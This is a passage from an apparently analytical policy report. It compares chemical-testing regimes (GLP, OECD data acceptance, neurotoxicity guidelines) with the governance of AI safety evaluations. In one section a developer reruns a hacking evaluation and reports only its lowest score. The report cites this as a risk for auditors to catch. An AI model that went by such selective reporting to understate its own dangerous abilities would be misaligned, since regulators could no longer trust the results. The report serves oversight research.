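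A US government programme called CLARITY-BPA later tried to combine the two kinds of research. A government laboratory ran a large GLP study and supplied university teams with animals and tissue from the same experiment. The government scientists saw few effects at low doses, while several university teams reported some. The two groups still disagreed about what the combined results meant.

A scoring system gave the preference for guideline studies a more formal role. Klimisch, Andreae and Tillmann, of the chemical company BASF, published it in 1997, and it became the standard method under REACH:

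| Klimisch score | Meaning | Typical study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable without restriction | Follows a recognised guideline or something very close to it, preferably under GLP |
| 2 | Reliable with restrictions | Departs from the guideline but is well documented and scientifically acceptable |
| 3 | Not reliable | Uses an unsuitable method, or too little documentation to convince an expert |
| 4 | Not assignable | Appears only as a short abstract or in secondary literature |

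A company can generally rely on a study without other evidence only if the study scores 1 or 2. The score does not assess whether researchers assigned animals to groups at random, whether the people judging the results knew which animals had received the chemical, or whether the groups were large enough. A university study that did all three well might get a 2, while a guideline study that used a strain of animal insensitive to the chemical might get a 1. The system is quick and predictable, which helps officials sort thousands of studies, but it is a better measure of whether a study followed the standard procedures than of how good the study was.

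EFSA has since changed its position on BPA considerably. Its 2023 limit rests on a study that found more of a certain immune cell in the spleens of mice. *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A*, an analysis by a commission of the German Research Foundation, argues that scientists do not know what this change means for health or whether it happens in people, and criticises the lack of access to raw data. GLP would have helped with the raw data, but it would not have shown what the cell count means. Official limits proposed since 2006 differ by a factor of 250,000, so the choice of studies has mattered far more here than the modest disagreements between repeated tests described earlier.

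### Falsified records and missing studies

GLP did not end fraud. In 1991 EPA announced an investigation of Craven Laboratories in Texas for allegedly falsifying data that chemical companies used to get pesticides approved. In October 2019 animal welfare groups published undercover film from a site run by LPT, a contract laboratory in the Hamburg area that worked under GLP. Former employees alleged that staff had also falsified studies, for example by replacing animals that had died, an abuse that FDA had complained of in the 1970s. In early 2020 Hamburg's authorities withdrew the laboratory's permission to keep animals, though it later resumed work under a new name.

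If the allegations are true, inspectors could easily have missed the problem. A study audit compares the report with the raw data, and the two will agree if a technician replaces a dead rat and never records the death. Inspectors also see only a sample. If a laboratory has 60 studies in its archive, six of them falsified, an inspector who audits three at random has just over a one-in-four chance of picking at least one falsified study, and must then recognise the falsification. At both IBT and LPT, much of the evidence came from people who had worked there, so protection for whistleblowers is a useful addition to inspection.

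A company with accurate records can also mislead a regulator by withholding some of them. For *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides in the European Union* (2023), Mie and Rudén took 35 studies of harm to the developing nervous system that companies had submitted to EPA and checked whether EU authorities had also received them. The companies had not disclosed nine of the studies (26%) to the EU authorities. Mie and Rudén judged that seven of the nine had an actual or potential effect on regulation.

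Companies involved replied that they had submitted everything the rules required at the time. Mie and Rudén disagree, since EU law required applicants to submit every study they had performed. Either way, better laboratory records would not have helped, because the authorities did not know there were other studies to ask for.

They propose comparing each application with other countries' files and with the lists of studies that GLP laboratories already keep. They also propose that authorities, rather than companies, commission the studies. The EU has taken a step in this direction by requiring companies and laboratories, since March 2021, to notify EFSA of any study for a pesticide application before the study begins. EFSA can therefore notice if a company leaves out a study with unwelcome results.

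Selective disclosure is probably a greater danger with AI evaluations than with chemical tests, because rerunning an evaluation may take an afternoon, while a rat study takes weeks or years. Suppose a model scores 70% on average on the hacking test, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points between runs. A developer that runs the test ten times and reports only the lowest score, with an accurate log of that run, will report about 65% on average.

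### What AI evaluators have in place of GLP

The closest AI counterpart to the GLP rules on final reports is STREAM, a voluntary standard for the model reports that developers publish with a new release. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and published it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). It starts with benchmark tests of abilities related to chemical and biological weapons. Under STREAM, developers should state the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, how they elicited the model's abilities, how many times they ran the test and how uncertain the result is.

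STREAM also covers some matters that a chemical laboratory would put in its study plan. Under STREAM, a developer's report should state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, what evidence would prove the developer's conclusion wrong, and whether the developer registered these conditions in advance. It should also state how long staff had to interpret the results before release, which matters because evaluators often work against a launch date. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer should show it to an independent third party and publish that party's statement.

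McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the underlying evaluation. GLP has a similar limit, but it comes with raw data, quality assurance and inspectors who can find out whether the report is true. STREAM lacks these checks, so a developer could satisfy every item in it with invented numbers.

Outside evaluators provide some of the missing independence. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organizations that test other companies' models, has published a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. Outside evaluators are weakest in these areas because the developer usually decides which model they may test, for how long, and what they may publish.

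Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose much deeper checks. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. They would have secure access to confidential information such as model internals, training records and staff interviews. The proposal has four levels of assurance, the first of which matches the best current practice. At level 2, the recommended near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more and take less on trust. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues concede that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

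Brundage and colleagues also address auditors' financial dependence on the companies they audit. GLP largely leaves this problem alone, and a chemical company chooses and pays its own laboratory, as Monsanto did with IBT. Brundage and colleagues want contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry, and disclosure of auditors' financial ties. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would reduce this dependence. Several of the proposal's many contributors work for organizations that assess AI models, so they could gain from a law that created demand for audits. Their argument still deserves consideration, but this conflict of interest is a reason for someone else to write the final rules.

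This comparison sets the main parts of GLP beside AI practice:

| Part of GLP | Closest AI counterpart | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Study plan signed in advance | STREAM's question about registering conditions in advance | Voluntary, and covers less than a full plan |
| One responsible study director | No standard role | Several teams may share an evaluation |
| Identity of the test item | Exact model version in STREAM; digital fingerprint of the weights | Outside evaluators often can't check which model they are using |
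| Raw data and archive | Computer logs of prompts, answers and tool use | No common rule on what to keep or for how long |
| Recorded deviations | Notes on failed runs and changed settings | No general duty to report them |
| Separate quality assurance | Outside evaluators and auditors | Access depends on the developer |
| Government inspection and study audit | Apparently none | Private audits may fill part of it |

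Some of these gaps would be easy to close. Software can record every step of an evaluation automatically, while a technician in an animal laboratory has to write down observations. The OECD principles require a way to verify the identity of a test item supplied by the sponsor, and laboratories keep a sample of each batch for most studies. A developer could similarly give evaluators a digital fingerprint of the model's weights and keep a copy of the tested version. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the evaluators would still need technical proof or an inspector to confirm that the fingerprint belongs to the model they tested.

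Requiring full GLP paperwork would also carry a risk, as the BPA dispute shows. If regulators counted only evaluations with signed plans and certified archives, they might ignore a university team that found a dangerous ability the official test had missed. It would be better to require strict records from anyone whose result can clear a model for release, and to let any credible finding of danger trigger a closer look.

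### New state laws and the missing inspectorate

American states have begun to make some of these practices legal requirements. *New York RAISE Act*, an article in the trade publication The Paypers (2026), compares two of the laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

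California also requires developers to publish a report when they release a new model, summarizing their assessment of catastrophic risks and stating the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with a penalty something like the one for a false GLP statement, but officials would first have to discover that a statement was false.

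Illinois goes further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An annual audit could check whether a company follows its published procedures. But a company may release and retire many models between audits, so auditors would also need to examine a sample of individual evaluations if regulators are to rely on the scores.

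None of these laws appears to create a government inspectorate for the laboratories and teams that run AI evaluations. New York is setting up an office to oversee developers, and the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Those powers are valuable, but repeating an evaluation is different from auditing the original one. If the Commission's experts measured a score of 75% and the developer had reported 65%, the difference might be due to fraud, chance or better elicitation by the experts. An inspector could examine the developer's logs to find out which.

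The nearest proposal to a GLP monitoring authority is the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues recommend. It would be a non-profit body modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States. The government would approve its standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would check the private auditors that Illinois will depend on, but it might not visit the developers' own evaluation teams, which do much of the testing.

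A government could start more modestly by having inspectors choose one published evaluation at each large developer every year, trace its score back to the logs, and compare the list of reported runs with the company's computing records to look for unreported runs. This would not rule out deception, but GLP has never done that either. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so a small team could visit all of them far more often than every two years.

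## Mutual acceptance of data and recognition of AI results between countries

An inspectorate can tell its own government whether a laboratory's records are sound, but it can't make another government use the results. For chemicals, the duty to accept results from other countries comes from the decision on mutual acceptance of data (MAD), which the OECD's governing Council adopted on 12 May 1981. Its operative text is about a page long and requires less of governments than the name suggests.

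### What the 1981 Decision requires

Part I of the Decision is legally binding. If a laboratory in one member country produces data under OECD Test Guidelines and good laboratory practice (GLP), the data "shall be accepted in other Member countries for purposes of assessment". Part II only recommends that countries use the guidelines and GLP in their own testing.

A government can therefore keep its own test and still accept its results, but it cannot reject a foreign study because the laboratory used the OECD method instead. This probably draws countries towards the common method anyway, since a test that every member must accept is more useful to companies.

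Governments kept the power to decide which data to require and how to interpret them. The OECD calls both the prerogative of national authorities. This helps explain why the Decision lasted while the minimum set of data became mostly a recommendation. Europeans and Americans could agree not to repeat each other's tests without agreeing on which tests a company had to run.

OECD decisions bind every member that does not abstain when the Council adopts them. The 1981 decision sets no penalty for a government that refuses valid data. It instructs the Environment Committee to review what members do and report to the Council, so compliance depends largely on pressure from other governments and companies.

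### One study in a second country

Suppose a laboratory in Argentina runs the 28-day study of the white powder, and the company sends the report to Japan. According to the OECD, Japan must accept the study if the laboratory followed an OECD guideline and GLP, Argentina's monitoring programme inspected the laboratory, and that programme passed an OECD evaluation.

If the study meets these conditions, Japan cannot ask the company to repeat it. But OECD (2015), a set of questions and answers on the system, explains that Japan can still reach its own conclusion. Argentine officials might use the earlier calculation and set a limit of 6 milligrams a day for a 60-kilogram worker. Japanese officials might decide that 28 days is too short, divide by a further 3 and set a limit of 2 milligrams. A worker who takes in 4 milligrams a day would then be within Argentina's limit but over Japan's, even though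 both limits are based on the same rat study.

Japan could also ban the powder. Its other options depend on the circumstances:

| Circumstance | What Japan may do |
|---|---|
| Japan does not require a 28-day study | Decide how to use the study, or leave it unused |
| The results are confusing or leave a question open | Require more tests |
| An older study, or one using a new method, also has evidence on the powder | Weigh it together with the Argentine study |
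| The laboratory is in a country outside the system, though inspectors from a member country visited it | Refuse the study |
| The test item is a type of product that Argentina's monitoring programme does not cover | Refuse the study |

The last case could happen. OECD's *Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD)* described Argentina's participation in 2021 as limited to industrial chemicals, pesticides and biocides (products such as disinfectants and wood preservatives). Japan would have had to accept the powder study then, but not a study of a new medicine from the same laboratory.

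The right to require more tests is a potential loophole. A government that distrusts a foreign result could call it confusing and order a near repeat of the test. It could also address its doubts more cheaply by asking Argentina's monitoring authority to inspect the laboratory or audit the study. According to the OECD, before 1989 a government with such doubts had to send its own inspectors abroad.

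Countries can go further and accept each other's conclusions. Viet Nam, for example, relies on other authorities' approvals of genetically engineered food and feed when it grants its own, without asking for more tests. This saves more work than accepting only data, but it makes sense only if both governments want roughly the same level of safety.

### Joining the system and updating its methods

Countries outside the OECD have been able to join the system for mutual acceptance of data since 1997. According to the OECD, a new participant starts as a provisional member that must accept data from the others, though they need not accept its data. It sets up a programme to inspect its laboratories, and a small team of experts from other countries observes an inspection from start to finish. If the programme passes, the OECD Council can invite the country to become a full participant. The OECD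 normally re-evaluates each programme every ten years.

Seven non-members have completed this process: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. China is not among them. Similar terms apply within the OECD. A member whose monitoring programme has not passed an evaluation must accept data from those whose programmes have, but OECD's *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes* notes that others need not accept its data in return. A government that wants its laboratories to sell studies abroad therefore has a strong reason to inspect those laboratories properly.

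The binding duty applies to whatever guidelines the OECD has adopted, so every new or revised method changes what governments must accept. For decades the Council, made up of countries' ambassadors, approved these changes. The OECD lists 31 sets of changes between 1983 and 2016, and the guidelines now include more than 160 methods. In April 2018 the Council authorised the OECD's chemicals committee to make the changes, because the guidelines are purely technical.

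AI tests would need something similar, since it would be impractical for ambassadors to approve a new set of test programs every six months. But some technical changes to an AI test would have political effects. If the guideline raised the computing budget from $100 to $1,000 per program, several models might cross the legal threshold without any change in the models or the law. Governments would have to decide in advance which changes a technical committee could make alone.

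### How the methods enter national law

The Decision binds governments, but companies have to follow national law. In the EU, the Test Methods Regulation of 2008 lists the methods suitable for producing data under REACH. The regulation used to reproduce the methods in full. In 2023 the EU added tables that match each endpoint with an OECD guideline, and it has been deleting the full descriptions as they become redundant.

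The European Commission adopted the latest update, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2025/2573*, on 18 December 2025. It adds three new environmental tests and updates several others, including the test for acute toxicity by inhalation, OECD guideline 403. The entry for that test now gives only the guideline's title and the year 2024. This is quicker than translating and reprinting the guideline, but because the entry names a particular version, the Commission must amend the regulation again when the OECD issues the next one. The 2024 versions reached EU law only at the end of 2025, and a delay of that length could make an AI test obsolete.

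The United States rewrites the OECD's test methods before it enforces them. In 1991 EPA began merging its own methods for industrial chemicals and pesticides with the OECD's. EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Test Guidelines* (2000) added 17 of the merged methods to the federal regulations, on top of the 11 added in 1997. A company has to follow one of these methods only when EPA issues a rule that requires tests on a particular chemical and cites that method.

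EPA's one significant change to the merged methods was to make certain optional steps mandatory. It had left more flexibility in the pesticide versions because a pesticide company needs EPA's approval and so has its own reasons to run a convincing study. A company ordered to test an industrial chemical may have no such reason, and it could do the minimum if many steps were only recommended. If the company follows the written procedure, EPA cannot demand further tests without starting a new rule, which typically takes years.

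Developers testing their own models for dangerous abilities are closer to the second kind of company. Most existing AI guidance is advice, and if legislators copied it into law unchanged, it would be hard to prove that anyone had broken it. Someone would first have to decide which steps are essential, as EPA did.

Test rules can also take existing data into account. In a notice about one such rule, EPA promised to withdraw any part of the rule if it received adequate data before testing began, including data from studies done under OECD guidelines and suitable GLP standards.

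### Where the figure of 309 million euros comes from

The OECD estimated in 2019 that its chemicals work saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year. OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* shows the calculation, which uses data from 2016 to 2018:

| Item | € million a year |
|---|---|
| Repeat tests avoided for new pesticides | 206.9 |
| Repeat tests avoided for new biocides | 61.3 |
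| Tests avoided for new industrial chemicals | 44.7 |
| Common formats for pesticide applications and reviews | 4.2 |
| Tests avoided for existing industrial chemicals | 0.8 |
| Cost of running the programme | −8.4 |
| Net saving | 309.5 |

The largest item is the cost of repeating pesticide tests. Companies introduce about 11 new pesticides a year, and testing each one costs €21.5 million. Each pesticide is sold in an average of 3.5 regions, so 2.5 regions receive data from somewhere else. The OECD assumes that, without common methods, each of those regions would reject 35% of the data and the company would have to repeat that share of the tests. Multiplying 11 by €21.5 million, 2.5 and 0.35 gives €206.9 million a year.

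The €309 million is the net saving from the whole chemicals programme, though the OECD often attributes it to MAD. The difference is small because avoiding repeat tests through MAD saves about €308 million before costs. Most of the other savings come from computer predictions and common formats.

The 35% is the weakest number because it estimates what would happen without MAD. It is an average of industry's answers to a survey in 2018. OECD's *Annex A. Responses from the survey of governments and industry* gives the averages but not how many companies answered or how much their answers varied. These companies benefit from MAD, and the OECD was assessing its own programme. The OECD considers the figure conservative because it assumes that countries would still accept about two-thirds of the data from unfamiliar methods. But without MAD, countries might also have made separate deals with each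 other, as the United States and the European Community were trying to do in 1978. If the share for pesticides and biocides were 20%, the net saving would fall to about €195 million.

The estimate leaves out some benefits, such as fewer repeat tests for medicines and fewer inspections abroad. It also leaves out large costs. The €8.4 million covers OECD staff and national delegates' time and travel, but not national inspectorates, laboratories' GLP paperwork or the validation of new methods. Some of those costs would exist without MAD, because governments would still want reliable data.

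According to the OECD, earlier reports estimated the annual saving at about €90 million and then, in 2010, at €177 million. Part of the increase since then comes from counting biocides for the first time and assuming that pesticides reach half a region more on average. The saving is probably large, but the figure is too uncertain to show how much it has grown.

### What governments have agreed on for AI

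No government has a comparable duty to accept AI evaluation results from abroad. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the closest thing to an international forum for agreeing on methods, and its work is voluntary. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarised the members' views in February 2026. They agreed that evaluations should be repeatable in principle and that report templates would help, but did not settle how flexible the templates should be or how much evaluators should disclose. The guidance that followed in July is meant to make results easier to compare, which is a condition for accepting them, but it does not oblige anyone to accept them.

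The OECD has its own AI reporting scheme, which grew out of the Hiroshima Process, a G7 initiative that produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers in 2023. Since February 2025, companies have been able to answer a common questionnaire on how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. Regulators can use them to compare companies' practices, but the answers are the companies' own descriptions, not test data from inspected laboratories, and no government has to act on them.

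The United States has gone further in testing models before release but has disclosed little about how it tests them. The executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls these arrangements a licensing system in practice. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reports that the administration was still refusing to release information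 on the framework in early November.

This kind of secrecy rules out anything like MAD. If a developer told the EU that its model had passed the American test, European officials would not know which tasks the testers used, how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities or what counted as passing. They might trust their American colleagues, but they could not interpret the result, and the developer would probably have to run another test for Europe.

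### A proposal for Britain and the EU

An early proposal for mutual recognition concerns the UK institute and the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. In *Looking Ahead*, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) sort the two bodies' shared tasks by how closely the bodies should work together. They suggest that the two could recognise each other's evaluation results, accredit evaluation developers consistently, and agree on who evaluates which systems. They recommend that the bodies work separately where an evaluation needs very sensitive information or access to the model.

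The brief gives recognition a single entry in a long table, under interpreting evaluations, and leaves the details to others. If recognition means agreeing on what a result shows, it goes further than Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD), which leaves interpretation to each country. The two bodies might find it easier to start by accepting each other's data.

The AI Office can investigate companies for breaking the law, while the UK institute cannot. When the brief appeared in March 2025, the UK institute had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office none. Under mutual recognition, the EU would at first mostly have used British results. The chemical system suggests that this need not be a problem, since its provisional members also accept other countries' data before those countries accept theirs.

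### How much duplicate testing there is to save

An international agreement to accept other countries' test data can be worthwhile even if it covers few products, as long as each test is expensive enough. In chemicals, about two-thirds of the estimated saving comes from 11 pesticides a year. The same could be true of AI, even though only a few companies build the most capable models and there may be little duplicate testing.

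AI evaluations are probably still much cheaper than a full set of pesticide tests. Suppose developers release 11 leading models a year and a full evaluation costs €1 million. With the same assumptions about regions and repeat tests, mutual acceptance would save about €9.6 million a year. That is only slightly more than the €8.4 million a year that the OECD and the participating countries together spend on running the chemicals programme, and it would matter little to the largest developers.

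Time may matter more to developers than money. If three regulators each wanted their own four-week evaluation and ran them one after another, a model could reach its last market two months later than with a single test. Competitors might have released something better by then. A single test would also save governments specialists' time, since few people can judge both a model and, say, the steps in making a pathogen. The 1981 Decision listed the scarcity of test facilities and specialist staff among its reasons.

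MAD also spares animals, an argument for it that doesn't apply to AI evaluations. The OECD estimates that its programme avoids the use of about 32,700 animals a year in tests of new industrial chemicals alone. Repeating an AI evaluation does little harm by comparison, and a second team with better tools may find an ability that the first team missed. A rule that discouraged repeats could therefore reduce safety.

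An AI agreement could avoid this problem by limiting what governments may demand from developers. A government would have to accept a valid result and could not make the developer pay to repeat the test before release, but it could still test the model at its own expense. Results would also need an expiry date. A rat study from 1995 may still be good evidence about a chemical, but a model's score on a hacking test can be out of date within months if someone builds a better scaffold.

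### Secret tests and rival states

A regulator that receives a chemical study can read the method and check the results for each animal. Regulators often can't do this with the most sensitive AI tests. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the Canadian institute argues for as much transparency as possible but would withhold test sets on weapons and hacking, along with details of how evaluators got past a model's safeguards. Publishing this material could help attackers or contaminate the tests.

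A foreign regulator that sees only a score of 65% can make little use of its right to interpret the data, because it can't tell whether the tasks were hard or the scoring was fair. Governments could share the tasks in confidence, but each additional copy would increase the risk of a leak. They could also borrow from the 1989 act on GLP, which allows one country to ask another to audit a study. The foreign regulator would send its questions, and inspectors who already had access would check the tasks and logs. This would reveal less than sharing the tasks, but the regulator would have to trust the inspectors.

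National security makes mutual recognition harder for AI tests. MAD covers medicines, pesticides, cosmetics, food additives and industrial chemicals, and governments rarely treat their toxicity as a military secret. But a test of whether a model can help build a weapon may reveal what the testers know about weapons, and a list of software flaws a model finds may be valuable to an intelligence agency. Thurnherr and colleagues note that the UK institute and the AI Office have particular relationships with defence agencies. Governments might therefore accept each other's results on fraud or data leaks long before they share anything on weapons, although testing models for weapons risks is among the work that most needs scarce specialists.

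Rival states have reasons to doubt each other's results. A country might suspect that its rival's evaluators are lenient with the rival's own companies, or that the rival demands test data to learn how foreign models work. Allies also disagree. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the UK and the US declined to sign the joint statement on AI, while tension grew between the US and the EU over technology regulation. Under these conditions, visiting each inspectorate once every ten years, as the OECD does, would be a weak safeguard.

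The lack of agreed methods is a more immediate obstacle, because countries cannot be required to accept data until it is clear which data qualify. But governments did not wait for perfect methods in 1981, and starting early has advantages. OECD countries began to cooperate on nanomaterials before most had developed full programmes of their own, and the OECD credits this early start for their common approach. For ordinary chemicals, by contrast, EPA had its own test methods by 1985 and spent much of the 1990s merging them with those used elsewhere.

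### Accepting data without agreeing on rules

This kind of agreement may be more useful than a common law to states that disagree about AI regulation. Suppose an inspected British team scores a model at 65% on the hacking test. One country requires safeguards at 60%, so the developer must add them there. Another requires them only at 70%, so it allows the model without them. A third has no rule and files the report. The countries don't have to agree on a rule, and the developer needs one test instead of three. The US could take part without adopting the EU's AI Act, just as it joined MAD without adopting Europe's fixed list of tests.

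Avoiding duplicate tests is a good argument for mutual acceptance, but it depends on at least two governments requiring similar data. If only the EU required an evaluation, there would be no second test to avoid. The American states that now regulate developers could create some of the overlapping requirements, and they might want to recognise each other's audits before the federal government makes any agreement with other countries. Countries would also have to agree whether to test the public product or the weights without safeguards.

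A small group of countries with similar requirements could start with one test that involves no weapons secrets, such as a test of whether an agent leaks personal data. They could require each member to let the others inspect its evaluators. They could also admit newcomers on the OECD's terms, under which a newcomer must accept members' data before members have to accept its own. MAD was open only to OECD members for its first 16 years. A developer selling its models outside the group would still face separate tests there, as chemical companies do in countries that have not joined MAD.

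## Behavioural endpoints in chemical testing

The duty to accept foreign data also covers tests of behaviour. Several OECD guidelines require laboratories to observe what animals do. In the 28-day study of the white powder, for example, staff would have to check the rats' reflexes, grip strength and movement. The most demanding of these guidelines, number 426, was adopted in 2007, 26 years after the first OECD guidelines, and it leaves many choices to the laboratory.

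Guideline 426 tests for developmental neurotoxicity, or harm to the developing nervous system. A chemical can damage a young brain without leaving obvious signs under a microscope, so laboratories also test how exposed animals later move, react and learn. The nine studies that companies did not disclose to EU authorities were developmental neurotoxicity studies.

### Two decades of drafts

Scientists began publishing experiments on this kind of harm in the early 1960s, and by the 1970s they wanted to know whether different laboratories would get the same results. *Interlaboratory Comparison of Behavioral Testing* (Butcher, Vorhees and colleagues, 1979) describes three laboratories that built identical mazes and followed the same written procedure but used different strains of rat. The number of errors made by healthy rats differed significantly between laboratories. But a group of rats with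 neurological damage averaged 28.3 errors, compared with 12.7 for healthy rats, and differed clearly from the healthy rats of every laboratory.

A larger comparison followed between 1978 and 1984, when six laboratories exposed rats to methylmercury or amphetamine in the womb and through their mothers' milk. In *A Retrospective Performance Assessment of the Developmental Neurotoxicity Study*, Makris, Raffaele and colleagues (2008) call the agreement between the laboratories excellent. The tests could detect changes of 5% to 20% from the values in unexposed rats.

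EPA published a draft protocol in 1986 and a final guideline in 1991. The OECD started work on its own version in 1995, using EPA's as a template. Experts met in Copenhagen, Washington and Tokyo over the next ten years, and governments commented on drafts in 1998 and 2003. The experts disagreed about how long to dose the animals, whether to dose unweaned pups directly and how to measure their brains. The OECD adopted its guideline in 2007, twelve years after starting work.

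According to Makris and colleagues, companies had submitted about 75 such studies to EPA's pesticide office by August 2006, before the OECD adopted its guideline.

### What guideline 426 fixes and what it leaves open

*Risk assessment of developmental neurotoxicity* (Beronius, Hanberg and colleagues, 2013), an evaluation from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, summarises the guideline's requirements. The laboratory gives pregnant rats the chemical every day from the sixth day of pregnancy until their pups are 21 days old. It uses at least three doses and an untreated group, with about 20 litters in each, so a test with three doses needs about 80 litters. For each test, it picks one male and one female pup at random from every litter. Ten pups from one litter would provide less information than ten from different litters, because littermates share a mother and tend to resemble each other.

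The guideline is fairly exact about the timing but much less exact about the tests:

| What the laboratory examines | When | What it can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Early behaviour, such as reflexes | At least twice before weaning | Which behaviours to record |
| Motor activity | At least once before weaning and once as a young adult | The device and the length of the session |
| Movement and the senses | In adolescence and as a young adult | The tests, such as how startle at a repeated loud noise fades |
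| Learning and memory | In adolescence and as a young adult | The task, such as a water maze |
| Brain weight and tissue | By day 22 and at the end of the study | Some details of the measurements |

The choice of task can decide the result. Suppose a pesticide weakens a rat's memory for places but not its memory for unpleasant events. One laboratory uses a water maze, in which rats must remember where a hidden platform is, and finds harm. Another tests whether rats avoid a compartment where they once received a mild shock, and finds none. Both have followed the guideline, so under mutual acceptance of data, other governments would have to accept either study for assessment, though they could still conclude that the second had missed an effect.

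### Eight laboratories and seven chemicals

The most detailed evidence on how far laboratories agree comes from the United Nations' International Programme on Chemical Safety (IPCS), in a series of papers called *The IPCS Collaborative Study on Neurobehavioral Screening Methods* (Moser, Becking and colleagues, 1997). Four laboratories in the United States and four in Europe tested seven chemicals on adult male rats. The study did not include exposure in the womb or tests of learning, so it is evidence about only some of the methods in guideline 426.

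An observer spent six to eight minutes with each rat, recording the 30 measures of a functional observational battery. The observer watched the rat in its cage, scored how much it resisted handling, and let it explore an open surface for three minutes while counting how often it reared on its hind legs. The observer then scored the rat's reactions to an approaching pencil, a touch, a click and a pinch on the tail, and measured its grip strength, its body temperature and the distance between its hind feet after a short drop. Afterwards an automatic device recorded how much the rat moved. According to the US rule on the battery, as copied in J. J. Keller's *Functional observational battery*, it is a way to detect gross deficits, not a detailed evaluation.

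The organizers trained one or two people from each laboratory for two days. At three laboratories, the people who collected the data had not attended the training. Each laboratory then had to show that it could detect the known effects of five positive controls. In their paper on this stage, Moser and colleagues report that all eight laboratories passed, though the size of the effects varied widely. The largest increase in activity caused by a fungicide that acts as a stimulant was 40% in one laboratory and 335% in another.

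For the main study, each laboratory received the seven chemicals under code numbers. It tested each one in single doses and in doses given five days a week for four weeks. This should have produced 112 studies across all the laboratories. The organizers expected the work to take 18 months, but it took more than three years. They accepted 102 sets of control data.

The other ten sets came from two laboratories. One had tested whole dose groups up to three months apart, so the organizers could not separate the effect of the dose from the effect of the date. They rejected nine of its studies. They also rejected one study from the other laboratory because its schedule did not match the rest.

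The organizers also had to discard some of the data from the studies they accepted. One laboratory reported mild tremors in an average of 41% of its untreated rats, which the organizers considered biologically implausible. At another laboratory, two of the 50 rats in some studies had not been put in the activity device and so had been handled less. When the organizers left out those two rats, some of the apparent effects of the chemicals on excitability disappeared.

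### How much untreated rats varied

Moser and colleagues first compared the rats before they received any chemical. These are the average coefficients of variation across the eight laboratories:

| Measure | Between rats in the same study | Between studies in the same laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1% | 0.6% |
| Forelimb grip strength | 13% | 9% |
| Hindlimb grip strength | 15% | 13% |
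| Distance between hind feet on landing | 20% | 8% |
| Motor activity | 36% | 16% |
| Number of times the rat reared | 44% | 15% |

The one per cent figure for temperature looks better than it should, because zero on the Celsius scale is arbitrary. It is more useful to compare the figure with the effect of a poison. One per cent of 38°C is about 0.4 degrees, while the insecticide parathion lowered the average temperature by 1.3 to 3.8 degrees in the proficiency tests, which is easy to detect.

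The spread between rats determines how large an effect must be for a laboratory to detect it. With ten rats in each group and a coefficient of variation of 36%, two groups would have to differ by about 34% for a standard test to find the difference statistically significant (2.1 × 36% × √(2/10)). For forelimb grip strength, a difference of about 12% would be enough. Across the eight laboratories, the average coefficient for motor activity ranged from 20% to 53%, and the laboratory with the highest coefficient found no significant effect of any chemical on activity.

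Baseline values also differed between laboratories with similar equipment. Two used essentially the same activity device, but their untreated rats averaged 677 and 282 units. Even grip strength, one of the steadier measures, depended on who held the rat. In one laboratory, average hind-leg grip strength ranged from 0.3 to 1.3 kilograms between studies, and certain observers always got higher or lower values than others.

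Observers' ratings of how strongly rats reacted varied most. On a scale from 1 (no response) to 5 (exaggerated response), the typical score for a tail pinch was 2 in three laboratories, 3 in two, 4 in two and 5 in one. Moser and colleagues measured how consistent these scores were by how much the share of rats with each common score changed between studies. The average coefficient was about 40%, though this isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table.

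Routine care explained some of the differences. One laboratory handled its rats every day for a week before testing and gave them the lowest scores for resistance to handling. It never found that a chemical made the rats less reactive, probably because their scores were already close to the minimum.

### Whether the laboratories agreed about the chemicals

Despite these differences, the laboratories mostly agreed on which chemicals harmed the nervous system. In the paper on the chemical tests, Moser and colleagues conclude that toluene was the only known neurotoxic chemical whose effects the laboratories generally failed to detect. All seven laboratories with usable data found severe problems with movement and posture after a dose of triethyl tin. After repeated doses of acrylamide, all of them reported weaker grip, an abnormal gait and hind feet that landed further apart. One laboratory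 missed the typical signs of DDT and one missed those of parathion, apparently because they tested the rats at the wrong time after dosing.

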